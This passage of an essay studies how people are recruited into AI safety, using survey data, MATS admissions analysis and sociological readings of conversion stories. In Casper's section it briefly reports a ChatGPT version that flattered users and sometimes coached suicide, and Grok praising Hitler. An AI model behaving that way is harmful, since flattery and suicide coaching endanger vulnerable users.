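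It is also too early to call Gowers a convert. He still has the same job, and he advises MAISI but doesn't work there. He is emphatic that he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular view about extinction, because he is far too uncertain to have one. He also says his points are probably not original. He wrote the post for people in the position he had been in a little earlier, hoping to nudge a few of them towards taking the problem seriously. If Yudkowsky reads it and wants to try their conversation again, Gowers thinks he might do better this time.

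## What surveys and admissions records show about recruitment

If Gowers becomes a convert, anyone compiling statistics will have to decide whether to credit the book or the people around him. In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whose careers it thought especially promising, and it then had to make this kind of decision about each of them.

Open Philanthropy funds groups, courses and writing that bring people into the field, and it wanted to know which of them worked. It says its staff asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people who were likely to do a great deal of good. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey and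 offered each $200. About 90% filled it in, which probably took three hours on average.

Most respondents were longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Many worked on AI, but others worked on preventing pandemics or building the effective altruism movement. The results therefore describe a wider group than AI safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy's own contacts picked the people in it.

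### How a friend becomes a book

Open Philanthropy asked each person for an "origin story" of one or two paragraphs, then asked how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas. The related ideas were most often the rationalists' work on reasoning and Bostrom's arguments about existential risk. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, read the answers and tagged each with up to three sources. About 15% of the answers got more than one tag, usually because the person couldn't remember which source came first or had come across two independently at about the same time.

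The hardest tag to apply was "personal contact". Rose gave it only where a friend, partner or relative was central to the story. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR to you, and you loved it and ended up spending a lot of your time on LessWrong, Rose would tag the story as HPMOR but not as personal contact. Rose reasoned that any friend could have made the recommendation, but no other book could have taken the novel's place. Rose admitted in a footnote that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

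Fortunately, Rose also recorded whether another person had played any part at all. According to Open Philanthropy, somebody had in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. The narrower tag came out about 10 percentage points lower, and

0.10 × 217 ≈ 22

Roughly twenty people mentioned someone who does not appear under "personal contact" in the main results, which instead list whatever that person had recommended, such as the novel, Yudkowsky's Sequences or one of Peter Singer's thought experiments.

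Rose's rule makes sense for a funder, who can pay to print more copies of a novel but can't easily create more friendships. It works poorly for studying recruitment networks because it excludes the people such a study is looking for. Even the 36% is more likely to be too low than too high. It includes only friends whom respondents thought to mention in a paragraph or two, and many of those who credited the 80,000 Hours website didn't say how they had found it. Of those who did, four had searched the web for something about careers that do good, and two had a friend who recommended it.

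Still, 36% is far below what Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson found for Nichiren Shoshu, where four in five members had joined through someone they knew. The two figures measure different things, since hearing of an idea is a much smaller step than joining a movement. But the survey gives some support to people who say they began by reading alone. No individual had introduced more than two respondents, which also counts against the idea that a few charismatic recruiters brought everybody in.

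The median respondent was 20 at first contact, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year was 2015, the year after *Superintelligence* appeared. Open Philanthropy had looked for people its advisers had noticed since mid-2017, so respondents seem to have taken two to four years to get noticed. The survey therefore missed most of the newest recruits, and it was too early to include anyone alarmed by ChatGPT.

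### What people credited later

To learn what had mattered after first contact, Open Philanthropy also asked respondents to choose the four things since the age of 11 that had most increased the good they expected to do. Only about 38% of the 867 answers named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or meeting place. The others ranged from medical school to a supportive family, and Rose remarks that organisations were competing for credit with answers like "my mom".

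Among the answers that named something specific, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, individual people 30%, writing 15%, and groups and online forums 10%. Open Philanthropy then showed all respondents a list of 34 organisations, works and meeting places and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. The list included individuals only as authors. Organisations now got 60% to 70% of the credit and writing 20% to 30%. The same respondents' answers made writing look considerably more important when friends and colleagues weren't among the choices.

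The list also affected how organisations ranked, Open Philanthropy reports. Local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Open Philanthropy itself moved from thirteenth or fifteenth to first or second. Respondents knew that it would read their answers, that the survey wasn't anonymous, and that it funded many of the other organisations, and Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking. Of 50 respondents Rose looked at closely, about a fifth had named an influence as one of the four most important in their lives, then passed over it for another when choosing from the list. Rose suspected that people asked whether an organisation had helped them may unconsciously answer whether they like it.

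An interviewer who asks which books influenced a guest limits the answer to books, much as a survey's list of options limits its responses.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists influences that scored highly however Open Philanthropy asked about them: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong scored highly on some measures but not others. The names that recur in interviews also recur in these answers from a much larger group, so interviewers alone are unlikely to be responsible for them. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit given to groups. Students who read the same books at other universities had much less chance of finding such a group on campus.

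Many of these results also depend on Open Philanthropy's opinion of the respondents. With help from advisers, it gave each person a secret score for the expected value of their career and counted high scorers' answers more heavily. OpenAI does much better with this weighting, because its employees tended to score highly and to think well of their employer. Rose warns that the data come mainly from success stories, because someone permanently put off by a LessWrong meeting would not have been invited to respond.

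### A larger and looser survey

The Effective Altruism Survey is open to anyone in the movement and gets about ten times as many responses. Respondents choose one answer when asked where they first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts were the most common answer and 80,000 Hours the second most common in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in *EA Survey 2022* and again in 2024.

| Where people first heard of effective altruism | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
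|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

LessWrong's share has fallen most. It introduced 39.1% of respondents to effective altruism in the 2014 survey, but fewer than 10% ten years later. The respondents include effective altruists who work on malaria or farm animals, so the decline doesn't prove that fewer AI safety researchers now start at LessWrong. Still, it makes it unwise to treat the stories of people who entered around 2010 as a guide to how newcomers arrive today.

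In 2024, about 25% of women said they had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, compared with about 15% of men. The best-known stories of solitary reading, including those of Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Turner, come from men.

The survey also asks what was important for getting involved, and respondents can choose several answers. In 2024, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact with effective altruists. About 61% of highly engaged respondents chose personal contact, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. The figures for 80,000 Hours were much closer, at 62% and 56%. Personal contact therefore seems more closely tied to deep involvement than 80,000 Hours is. But highly engaged people also go to more meetings and make more friends there, so some of the personal contact must be a result of their engagement.

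How respondents reach the survey also affects the results. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who found 80,000 Hours important falls from 59.2% to 53.2%. When Rethink Priorities ran the same check in 2020, it called the result an extreme over-correction, because the people 80,000 Hours recruited are naturally the ones who still follow its links. The true figures are probably between the two.

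Rethink Priorities' researchers also read 1,196 of the 2024 descriptions of first contact to see how many involved organised outreach. In 31.2%, somebody had promoted the movement to the respondent, for instance through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, the respondent had come across material made by effective altruists, such as a careers page found by searching. The remaining 44.8% came some other way, which includes hearing from a friend. The coding rule matters here too, because a friend who runs the local group might count as outreach or as a friend, depending on how the respondent describes the contact.

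### Asking people who had not been persuaded

Both surveys ask people who are already involved to look back. Vael Gates, one of the eleven researchers Nonlinear had interviewed for its collection, and Collin Burns instead gave ordinary machine learning researchers introductory readings and talks on AI safety and asked what they thought. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports the answers of 28 people, chosen at random from researchers with papers at three leading conferences in 2021. Each rated the materials from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them.

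A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, came first. A talk by Gates and an essay by the machine learning researcher Sam Bowman tied for second, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell. The researchers tended to dislike an essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and liked a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith even less, though effective altruists generally admired both. The researchers' common complaints were that they wanted to hear from people who worked in AI, disliked philosophical approaches and talk of existential risk, and wanted evidence rather than speculation.

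Hyvärinen had reacted in much the same way when she preferred Russell's equations to Bostrom's aliens. The experiment suggests that her reaction was fairly ordinary for someone with her training, and that the texts insiders remember as turning points may owe much of their effect to the kind of people who choose to read them.

Readers on LessWrong soon objected that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so the researchers may have liked them best because they contained so little to dispute. One reader thought a typical researcher would finish the posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field with arguments behind it. Another wanted to ask how much each piece had changed people's minds, and a third wanted to swap the authors' names to see whether the researchers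 were judging the arguments or the reputations. Gates agreed that status seemed to matter but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to test this. Gates's own talk was among the materials tested, and Gates guessed that the participants knew whose it was but thought they had generally been quite willing to criticise.

Conversation may influence researchers more than reading does. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks, then followed up five or six months later. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But they were telling this to the person who had interviewed them, and a change in beliefs doesn't necessarily lead to a change of career. Nobody gave a similar group something to read and asked them the same question half a year later, so there is no direct comparison with reading.

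### Getting into MATS

Entering the field now takes more than being convinced that AI safety matters, and perhaps always did. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications had grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and MATS had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

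The growth fits the idea that startling new AI systems sent people looking for safety work. But jobs at the leading AI companies had also become some of the best paid and most prestigious anywhere, and a MATS fellowship is good preparation for them. In an argument on LessWrong, a critic who hires for another organisation thought the prospect of these jobs increasingly drew applicants. One claim was that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's side rejected that claim, but agreed that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments than on reading about strategy, and considered this an improvement. If the critic is right, a growing number of researchers may enter AI safety without any conversion to describe.

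The fullest record of who gets in is MATS (2026), an analysis of five rounds of applications. MATS staff almost certainly wrote it, since it draws on internal data and recommends how to choose the next fellows, but no page confirms this. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and helped to score the rest. About 600 went on to the mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

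Applicants could name up to two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares types of referee and finds that those from AI safety organisations made the biggest difference. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had such a referee, but only 7.2% of those who had none. This gap may mean that people enter through acquaintances, but it may simply reflect experience, because a referee at an AI safety organisation has often supervised the applicant's work there. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, 140 (74%) had no such referee. Among applicants for experimental research who had already reached the mentors, having such a referee predicted success only slightly better than chance.

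Even so, the analysis recommends that MATS highlight these referees more to its reviewers. If MATS does, an applicant's connection to one of them, which now partly reflects experience, will become an advantage in itself.

Applicants also had to put a list of AI risks in order of importance, and MATS compared their order with one of its own. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into five groups by how closely the two orders agreed. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the closest group and 3.8% of the furthest. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in made almost no difference. Close agreement may show that an applicant has thought carefully about the subject or has learned what the field believes, and the score doesn't separate the two. Either way, people who order the risks as MATS does are more likely to become fellows,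 so an interviewer who later meets them will find that they agree about which risks matter most, and some of that agreement existed before they met one another.

Selection is also rather haphazard. Everything MATS could measure in an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows, depending on the round. Scores on a standard programming test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. MATS must have turned away many people who were about as promising as some of those it took.

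In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former MATS fellows answered a survey about what they got out of the programme. In MATS's table, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying text ranks connections and résumés first, which contradicts the table. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together were given more than twice as often. All three concern how an employer would hear of a fellow or come to trust them. The survey was voluntary, and fellows who had done well probably had more reason to reply.

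### The comparison nobody has published

In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS. The specialist was new to the field and had no connection to any of the programmes. None of them had published a randomised trial or compared participants with rejected applicants or a matched group. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. The auditor estimated that funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

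A programme's high success rate can mean little without a comparison. Jamie Bernardi, who had run a well-known introductory course, wrote in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest programmes, made the same point about its participants. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of former fellows said they would have come without a stipend, and the auditor thought people that determined would probably have entered the field anyway. Some would have, but someone willing to work unpaid may still not know anyone who could supervise them.

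The programmes already have most of what they need for a better test, because they score applicants and turn most of them away. The auditor proposed comparing the people just above the cut-off with those just below it. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the two groups are nearly identical except that one got in. If 70% of those who barely got in were working in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 55% of those who barely missed, the programme would have raised the chances of people near the cut-off by about 15 percentage points. The programme could accurately advertise the 70%, but that figure would overstate its effect. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on public career profiles without a survey. The groups near each cut-off are small, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

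Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme exists mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, and that many of them might have arrived eventually. He doubted that an experiment assigning places at random would be worthwhile, because the mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor answered that reviewing old applications would disturb nobody. Someone who had worked on another programme, ML4Good, objected that its three best participants probably mattered more than the other twelve together, and that nobody comparable had been turned away. The auditor thought that such outstanding people were also the most likely to succeed without help. The audit soon led ML4Good to publish its own assessment and say it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next group.

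This gap matters more than the money for the history of recruitment. A former fellow who says "MATS got me into AI safety" is describing a real sequence of events. But to judge whether the fellowship caused what followed, we would need to know what the applicant who narrowly missed a place did that year, and no programme has published that.

### Whether it is one culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) studied recruitment from outside the field. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024), they argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have become a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine four activities that they think hold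 it together: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

These activities may strengthen one another. A student who asks for career advice learns which problems the community considers urgent and where people discuss them. Forum users estimate when the danger will arrive and how likely it is, and research papers can cite those forecasts to justify the work. Prizes pay newcomers to write about questions that someone in the community chose, and the judges often come from the community too. By the time students apply for jobs, they know what to read, whom to quote and how people in the field talk.

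The paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who studies computer science, worries about its ethics and wants to meet people who feel the same. The student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the forums, and later takes a job building language models. Here the student wants company before reading the book. Ahmed and her colleagues say the scenario is close to a real path, and it resembles Casper's, but it is their own composite, so it doesn't show how often people take that path.

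On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the recruits she and her colleagues had noticed came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They shared a small canon, including *Superintelligence* and books by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. In 2022 the community "wasn't that big", but it was very well funded, and much of its research appeared on forums without peer review.

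The surveys support parts of this. Open Philanthropy's respondents repeatedly named the same few authors and organisations, and MATS's mentors favoured applicants who agreed with its ranking of the risks. But no single influence received more than 10% of the credit on Open Philanthropy's list, which makes the culture look less uniform than a canon of three or four books would suggest. Physicists also learn from the same textbooks and hire each other's students, and this isn't taken to mean that their results are false. The stronger objection is that a community like this may fail to notice its mistakes. Ahmed clearly thought it had made some, since she told the podcast that universities and companies had fallen for "hype". Much of what she called speculative in 2024, at least about how capable AI would become, seemed much less speculative two years later, but that doesn't settle whether the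 community is good at catching its own errors.

The paper made little impression on LessWrong, where it might have mattered most. Somebody posted the abstract and introduction there, and the comments were about how hard they were to read. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, quoted the paper with approval in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), but argued that the community was too varied to dismiss as insular. He pointed to its members in many countries and professions, some of whom would lose money if governments restricted AI. But he traced much of this international reach to local chapters of effective altruism, so members from different countries may still have read the same things before joining.

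Others accept the criticism and want to fix the problem. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie proposes a code of practice for the field whose principles include independent checking. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a sample of ten can show only that such checks are uncommon.

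Transformer, a publication whose main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, concedes more than Frazier does. It describes researchers who live with, date and work beside one another in a few cities. It also notes that academics often marry academics, and that a field that worked almost alone for a decade was bound to be close-knit. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

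Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had recently been choosing people for a new team called Dovetail. He told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger, who was "literally a random person from the internet". Someone who joined his team through a friendship might accurately describe the essays that had convinced them but not think to mention that they already knew Altair.

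## The recurring scenes and how they shape the telling

People who describe how they came to AI safety draw on a fairly small set of scenes. They come across a text, resist it, or look for an answer to its argument and fail to find one. They think of a child or grandchild, give up a career, or get help from somebody. Since 2023, many have also described being startled by a machine. A recruit who remembers the essays but leaves out the friend who helped has picked one scene over another, probably without noticing.

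The table below compares eleven accounts in rough chronological order. Ten of the tellers came to worry about AI, or at least to take the danger seriously, while Hyvärinen stayed unsure. "Text by chance" means the teller first came across the argument in writing and doesn't mention anyone recommending it. "Help" means another person's question, gift or company moves the story along. A dash means the main versions of the story leave the scene out, though the teller may well have lived through it.

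| Who and when | Text by chance | Resistance | No answer found | Child or grandchild | Career given up | Help | Startling machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000–2002 | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Tallinn, 2009 | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Karnofsky, 2013–2015 | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Wise, 2011–2017 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Turner, 2017–2018 | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – |
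| Casper, 2018 | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Hyvärinen, 2019–2022 | – | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Hinton, 2023 | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Tsimerman, 2026 | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Aaronson, 2026 | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Gowers, 2026 | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |

Resistance and help are the most common scenes, each appearing in seven accounts. They are also the only two scenes in Hyvärinen's row, so neither is enough to separate people who are persuaded from people who aren't. Children and unanswerable arguments are rare, each appearing in three accounts.

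Some scenes belong to one period. All four people who began with a text found by chance had done so by 2018, and all four who mention a machine changed their minds in 2023 or later. Part of this is unsurprising, since GPT-4 did not exist in 2009. The reason the unanswerable argument disappears after Karnofsky is less obvious. Nothing AI could do in 2009 was frightening, so Tallinn had to base his story on an argument, while Hinton could point to a program. Children appear only in the later accounts, perhaps because several of the earlier tellers were students or not much older.

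These accounts come from eleven people who have talked or written at length about themselves, so they show what tellers find worth including but not how often these scenes occur in the whole field.

### What a scene does for its teller

McKinnon borrows a definition from the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman, who said that people give an "account" when they have done something others find surprising or questionable. A doctoral student who drops his research on molecules to work on preventing the end of the world has done such a thing. Listeners will wonder whether somebody recruited him, whether he is gullible and whether he means it, and by telling the usual scenes he answers these doubts before anyone raises them.

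Tallinn says he "stumbled upon" Yudkowsky's writings, which suggests that nobody led him there. Describing initial resistance also makes the teller look independent. Someone who fought the idea for years seems to have yielded only to good reasons, and so looks less suggestible than someone who accepted the danger at once. Because the scene is so useful to the teller, it deserves some suspicion. It is more believable when the reason for resisting is unflattering, as with Wise's dislike of "California tech guys" and Gowers's fear of having to do something about the problem.

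Admitting an error works in a similar way. Having been wrong for six years is embarrassing in most professions, but rationalists prize changing one's mind, and a writer who does it in public gains standing among them. Yudkowsky's confession and Karnofsky's list of changed views may be honest, and they also show readers that the writers live by the community's standards. McKinnon thinks one of the main purposes of a conversion story is to show that the teller is a competent member. Another is to maintain the new identity, since a person who has told friends how he changed has one more reason to stay changed.

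The scene of the unanswerable argument makes a social event seem private. "I looked for a flaw and couldn't find one" involves only a reader and an argument, with no hosts, housemates or donors. Tallinn met Yudkowsky and went on discussing the case with other people for years, but the short version of his story can be told almost without them. The scene also makes a personal result sound general. Someone who finds no flaw has learned only that his own search failed, and another person may find one. Garfinkel worked at Bostrom's institute, and later explained at length why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* convincing.

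People also get more of their reasoning from others than they realize. Gowers admits that he finds it hard to tell what he has read from what he has worked out by thinking about it, and he expects that even his own thoughts have already occurred to many people. Few people who tell these stories are so careful, and someone who spent months among people discussing the same argument might sincerely remember coming up with much of it alone.

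Mentioning a child makes a probability concrete. It lets a mathematician who has been discussing percentages admit he is afraid without presenting his fear as evidence. People in the community also use the image often. When Yudkowsky looked for a scientist to debate in 2024, he asked for someone who would take seriously whether "everyone on Earth including kids" was about to die. Gowers quotes that request in the post that mentions his grandson. He may well have thought of the boy without prompting, but he was writing for readers who already knew the image.

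Giving up a career is evidence that the teller is sincere, and its strength depends on what the teller risked. In *Swimming Upstream*, Turner says he risked leaving a paid research position with no promise of money after the summer. He might have had to end his studies or take on serious debt. He did a pre-mortem, imagining that he regretted the move a year later and asking what had gone wrong. For a graduate student in 2018, the move was a gamble, which is good evidence of sincerity. The same scene is weaker evidence in 2026, when a newcomer who leaves a doctorate for a safety team may be moving to a better-paid and more admired job.

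Hardly anyone includes a scene about pay or status. Catherine Olsson, who cheerfully mentioned both to Wiblin, is the main exception. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this is a general weakness. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that rationalists and effective altruists, himself included, think much less clearly about how incentives and power skew their judgement than about other things. He had often discussed the problem in the abstract, but then accepted a job at an organisation called Resolution without properly considering how joining it might be bad.

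### Two accounts and the four signs

Snow and Machalek identified four signs of a convert: they rewrite their biography around the new belief, attribute everything to a single kind of cause, refuse comparisons, and act as a convert in every part of life. Turner's 2018 essay and Gowers's 2026 post are useful to compare because Turner reorganised his life, while Gowers has so far only joined a panel.

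Turner fits the sign about causes best. He had recently ended a relationship, attended a workshop and changed his field of research, and he says that nearly every change came from deliberately applying Yudkowsky's Sequences. Another person might have given separate reasons for each. He also rewrites his biography a little. He calls himself as he was a few months earlier "January-Trout", much as Yudkowsky writes of Eliezer1997, and he rejects that earlier self's belief that he needed years of labour to become worthy of the work.

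The sign about comparisons doesn't fit Turner well. When Snow remarked that the Buddhists' leader seemed charismatic, one member bristled and insisted that nobody could compare him with figures like Martin Luther King. Turner volunteers an unflattering comparison, writing that most graduate students who disagree with an adviser in this way are probably mistaken and later regret it. He accepts that he belongs to this group but doesn't conclude that he is wrong, arguing that someone who has examined an argument closely has less need to rely on an expert's reputation. He also made a habit of reading clever people who disagreed with him, and when he saw that the computer scientist Dan Weld had said something he disputed, he went straight to Weld's interview.

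In 2018 Turner also seemed to be taking on the convert's role. He wrote that people should do something about the danger and that he was one of those people, then asked the reader, "are you?" He now begins his LessWrong profile, under the name TurnTrout, by saying that he doesn't use the site much anymore. He also writes there that he signed a legal brief as an AI expert in support of Anthropic, although he works for a competitor, and that he speaks only for himself. The four signs would give different results for him in 2018 and 2026.

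Gowers shows half of the first sign. He now sees his old objections as beginner's arguments, which is a convert's "then I thought." But he doesn't go on to "now I know," because he says he is far too uncertain to recommend a view. He offers no single cause for his change. He makes comparisons freely, likening his earlier self to people who deny climate change and his reluctance to read about AI to his reluctance to read about animals. He also suggests that the better people treat animals, the easier it is to hope that a superhuman AI might treat people well, though he adds that the hope may not be realistic.

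"Adhesion", an older term that Snow and Machalek mention, suits him better. The historian Arthur Darby Nock used it for people who join in a group's activities as a useful supplement to their old life, with "a foot on each side of the fence".

Bögre, in *Conversion, Personal Identity, Life History*, applied the signs of conversion to devotees of Krishna and compared monks with ordinary followers, assuming that conversion changes some devotees more than others. In this comparison, Turner in 2018 resembled the monks more than Gowers does now. But the signs describe how people talk, and both men are practised writers who know how a convert sounds. A writer who is afraid of looking like a zealot can add a few doubts and comparisons, so the absence of a sign is weaker evidence than its presence.

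### The same person, four years apart

Stephen Casper told his story to Nonlinear's interviewer for the 2022 collection and to Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates in 2026. In the first version, he was already active in his university's effective altruism club when reading *Superintelligence* led him to switch from biology to AI. In the second, Shapira asked when he had first got into AI safety, rationality "or anything adjacent", and suggested effective altruism as a possible answer. Casper replied that "this all started back in 2018", when he read *Superintelligence*. He mentioned effective altruism only afterwards, as a community whose ideas he had spent some time "marinating" in.

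In the 2022 version, the community came before the book, but in 2026 the order is reversed. By Lofland and Skonovd's test of whether people believed first or took part first, the later version is an intellectual conversion and the earlier one probably isn't.

The difference between the two accounts could be innocent. Casper was answering in a few sentences at the start of a long conversation, and he may have taken the question to be about AI alone. The earlier version is also in an interviewer's words. But he has since moved away from effective altruism, and now calls himself "EA adjacent, adjacent, adjacent". His story no longer begins with the club, though he still explains his choice of career as an effective altruist would, saying he chose AI over biotechnology because it seemed a better opportunity to improve the world.

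The ending has changed too. Nonlinear's version ends with Casper starting a doctorate at MIT. By 2026 he had finished it and was about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard. He told Shapira that he had begun with a mainstream view, learned largely from Bostrom, and had started "thinking more critically" in 2022 and 2023. He now puts the chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 10%, and thinks most of the danger comes from companies and governments that fail to take known precautions. His examples include a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and sometimes coached suicide, and the chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler. He said that by the end of 2023 researchers had understood the causes of both failures well enough to prevent them. He would like to stop research on aligning superintelligent systems with their makers' goals.

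In this version, his first conversion becomes the mistaken belief that a later one corrected. According to McKinnon, people can tell their story only from the point they have reached, so a new ending changes which events count as the beginning. Someone who has left a faith tells a different story from someone who stayed, and McKinnon thinks neither story is truer for that reason. Casper also knows that his story is a common one. He called *Superintelligence* a "reasonably well-trodden path" and told Shapira, "You've heard it all."

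Sonia Joseph's story changed less. She is an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta who first read HPMOR at 14. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes her as an ambitious, neurodivergent Indian American who felt out of place at a suburban high school in Massachusetts. She read the novel four times and said it appealed to "smart outsiders". In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a later New York Times article, she said the book "attracts outsiders", but this time her example was a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion.

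Joseph's age, the novel and the word "outsiders" are the same in both accounts, which suggests that the facts are accurate and that she has told the story often. McKinnon says that researchers can often sense when a story is well rehearsed, because the teller has cut the stray details and polished the rest. But the outsider has changed from Joseph herself to an imagined reader. Either she had come to see her experience as typical, or the two reporters kept different parts of what she said; the Kansas example certainly suited an article about religion.

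### How insiders sorted the stories

Effective altruists noticed early that their stories fell into types. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, a forum post from early 2015, sorts the ways people came to effective altruism as a whole, including its work on poverty and animals, using conversations and figures from the previous year's survey. It begins by distinguishing how people first heard of effective altruism from what convinced them of its ideas. The writer thought most of the effective altruists in those conversations had held the ideas before they heard the name.

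The categories are friends, independent discovery, local groups, organisations and websites, the press, Peter Singer, and other social movements. A single question about "how you got into it" would have mixed how respondents first heard of effective altruism with what influenced them. Only 42 respondents first heard of it through GiveWell, but 267 called GiveWell important in getting them involved or changing what they did. For local groups, the numbers were 12 and 97.

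The writer had the most trouble with independent discovery. The writer concedes that nobody reaches such conclusions without outside influence, since a student who works out effective altruism from utilitarianism first learned about utilitarianism somewhere. LessWrong topped both lists, but the writer suspected that people who find the site mostly share its outlook already. Years later, Hyvärinen's friends told her much the same about *Superintelligence*.

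Readers argued in the comments about how far to trust the figures. One estimated that the survey had reached between a quarter and a half of all effective altruists and had oversampled LessWrong users. Another reader's story fits at least three categories. As a first-year student, this reader decided to give away almost everything and drank seven cups of tea a day to keep off hunger. A few months later Jason Matheny, whom the student's mother worked for, came to dinner and talked about altruism. He became a mentor and eventually introduced the student to 80,000 Hours.

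The taxonomy sorts stories by channel and has no category for people who resisted, or who changed their minds because of a child. That makes sense for a movement that wants to grow, since it can support more local groups but has no control over family events such as the birth of a grandson. Some members wanted to use the stories to recruit others. *Pipe dream collated stories for how and why we got into EA* asked people to send in "a paragraph or three" about their route into the movement, after its author read advice that listeners respond better to stories than to facts. A collection made for that purpose will favour moving stories. In *EA origin story round up*, a later collection, one contributor was delighted by how many people's stories began with HPMOR.

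### Similar stories or similar lives

The simplest explanation for the repetition is that similar things happened to similar people. Many of them were clever, mathematical students who spent a lot of time online, where HPMOR, the Sequences and *Superintelligence* were easy to find. The timing supports this explanation, because AI systems began to appear in the stories soon after they began to startle people. If tellers had only been following a pattern, they could have kept crediting a book after 2023, when that story was familiar and respectable.

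The explanation works less well for inner events. Almost everyone who changes their mind about something important is reluctant at some point and talks to somebody about it. Tellers have plenty of such moments to choose from, so the pattern can influence which ones they include without anyone making anything up. The pattern of resistance followed by surrender is also much older than AI safety. McKinnon traces many conventions of the conversion story to the evangelical Protestants of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so a teller could have absorbed the pattern from novels, films or church.

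Comparing insiders with outsiders might help separate the two explanations, but two outsiders are too few to settle the matter. Hinton never belonged to the rationalist community, and his story has no chance discovery of a text, no years of resistance and no helpful friend. This suggests that the community taught its members to include such scenes. But Gowers did not belong to it either, and his account has both resistance and help.

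The two explanations also overlap, because people use stories to decide what to do as well as to describe it afterwards. McKinnon takes this point from Ricoeur, who thought that the stories we absorb as children shape how we act. Turner gives an example. When he had his first research idea, he walked out to his porch, looked up at the sunset and thought, "I'm going to write a post about this at some point, aren't I?" He was turning the moment into a scene as it happened. He had just read hundreds of essays in which a lone thinker takes on a neglected problem, and then he did the same. Because his experience itself resembled those essays, his account of it may still be entirely accurate.

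### Testimony, faith and evidence

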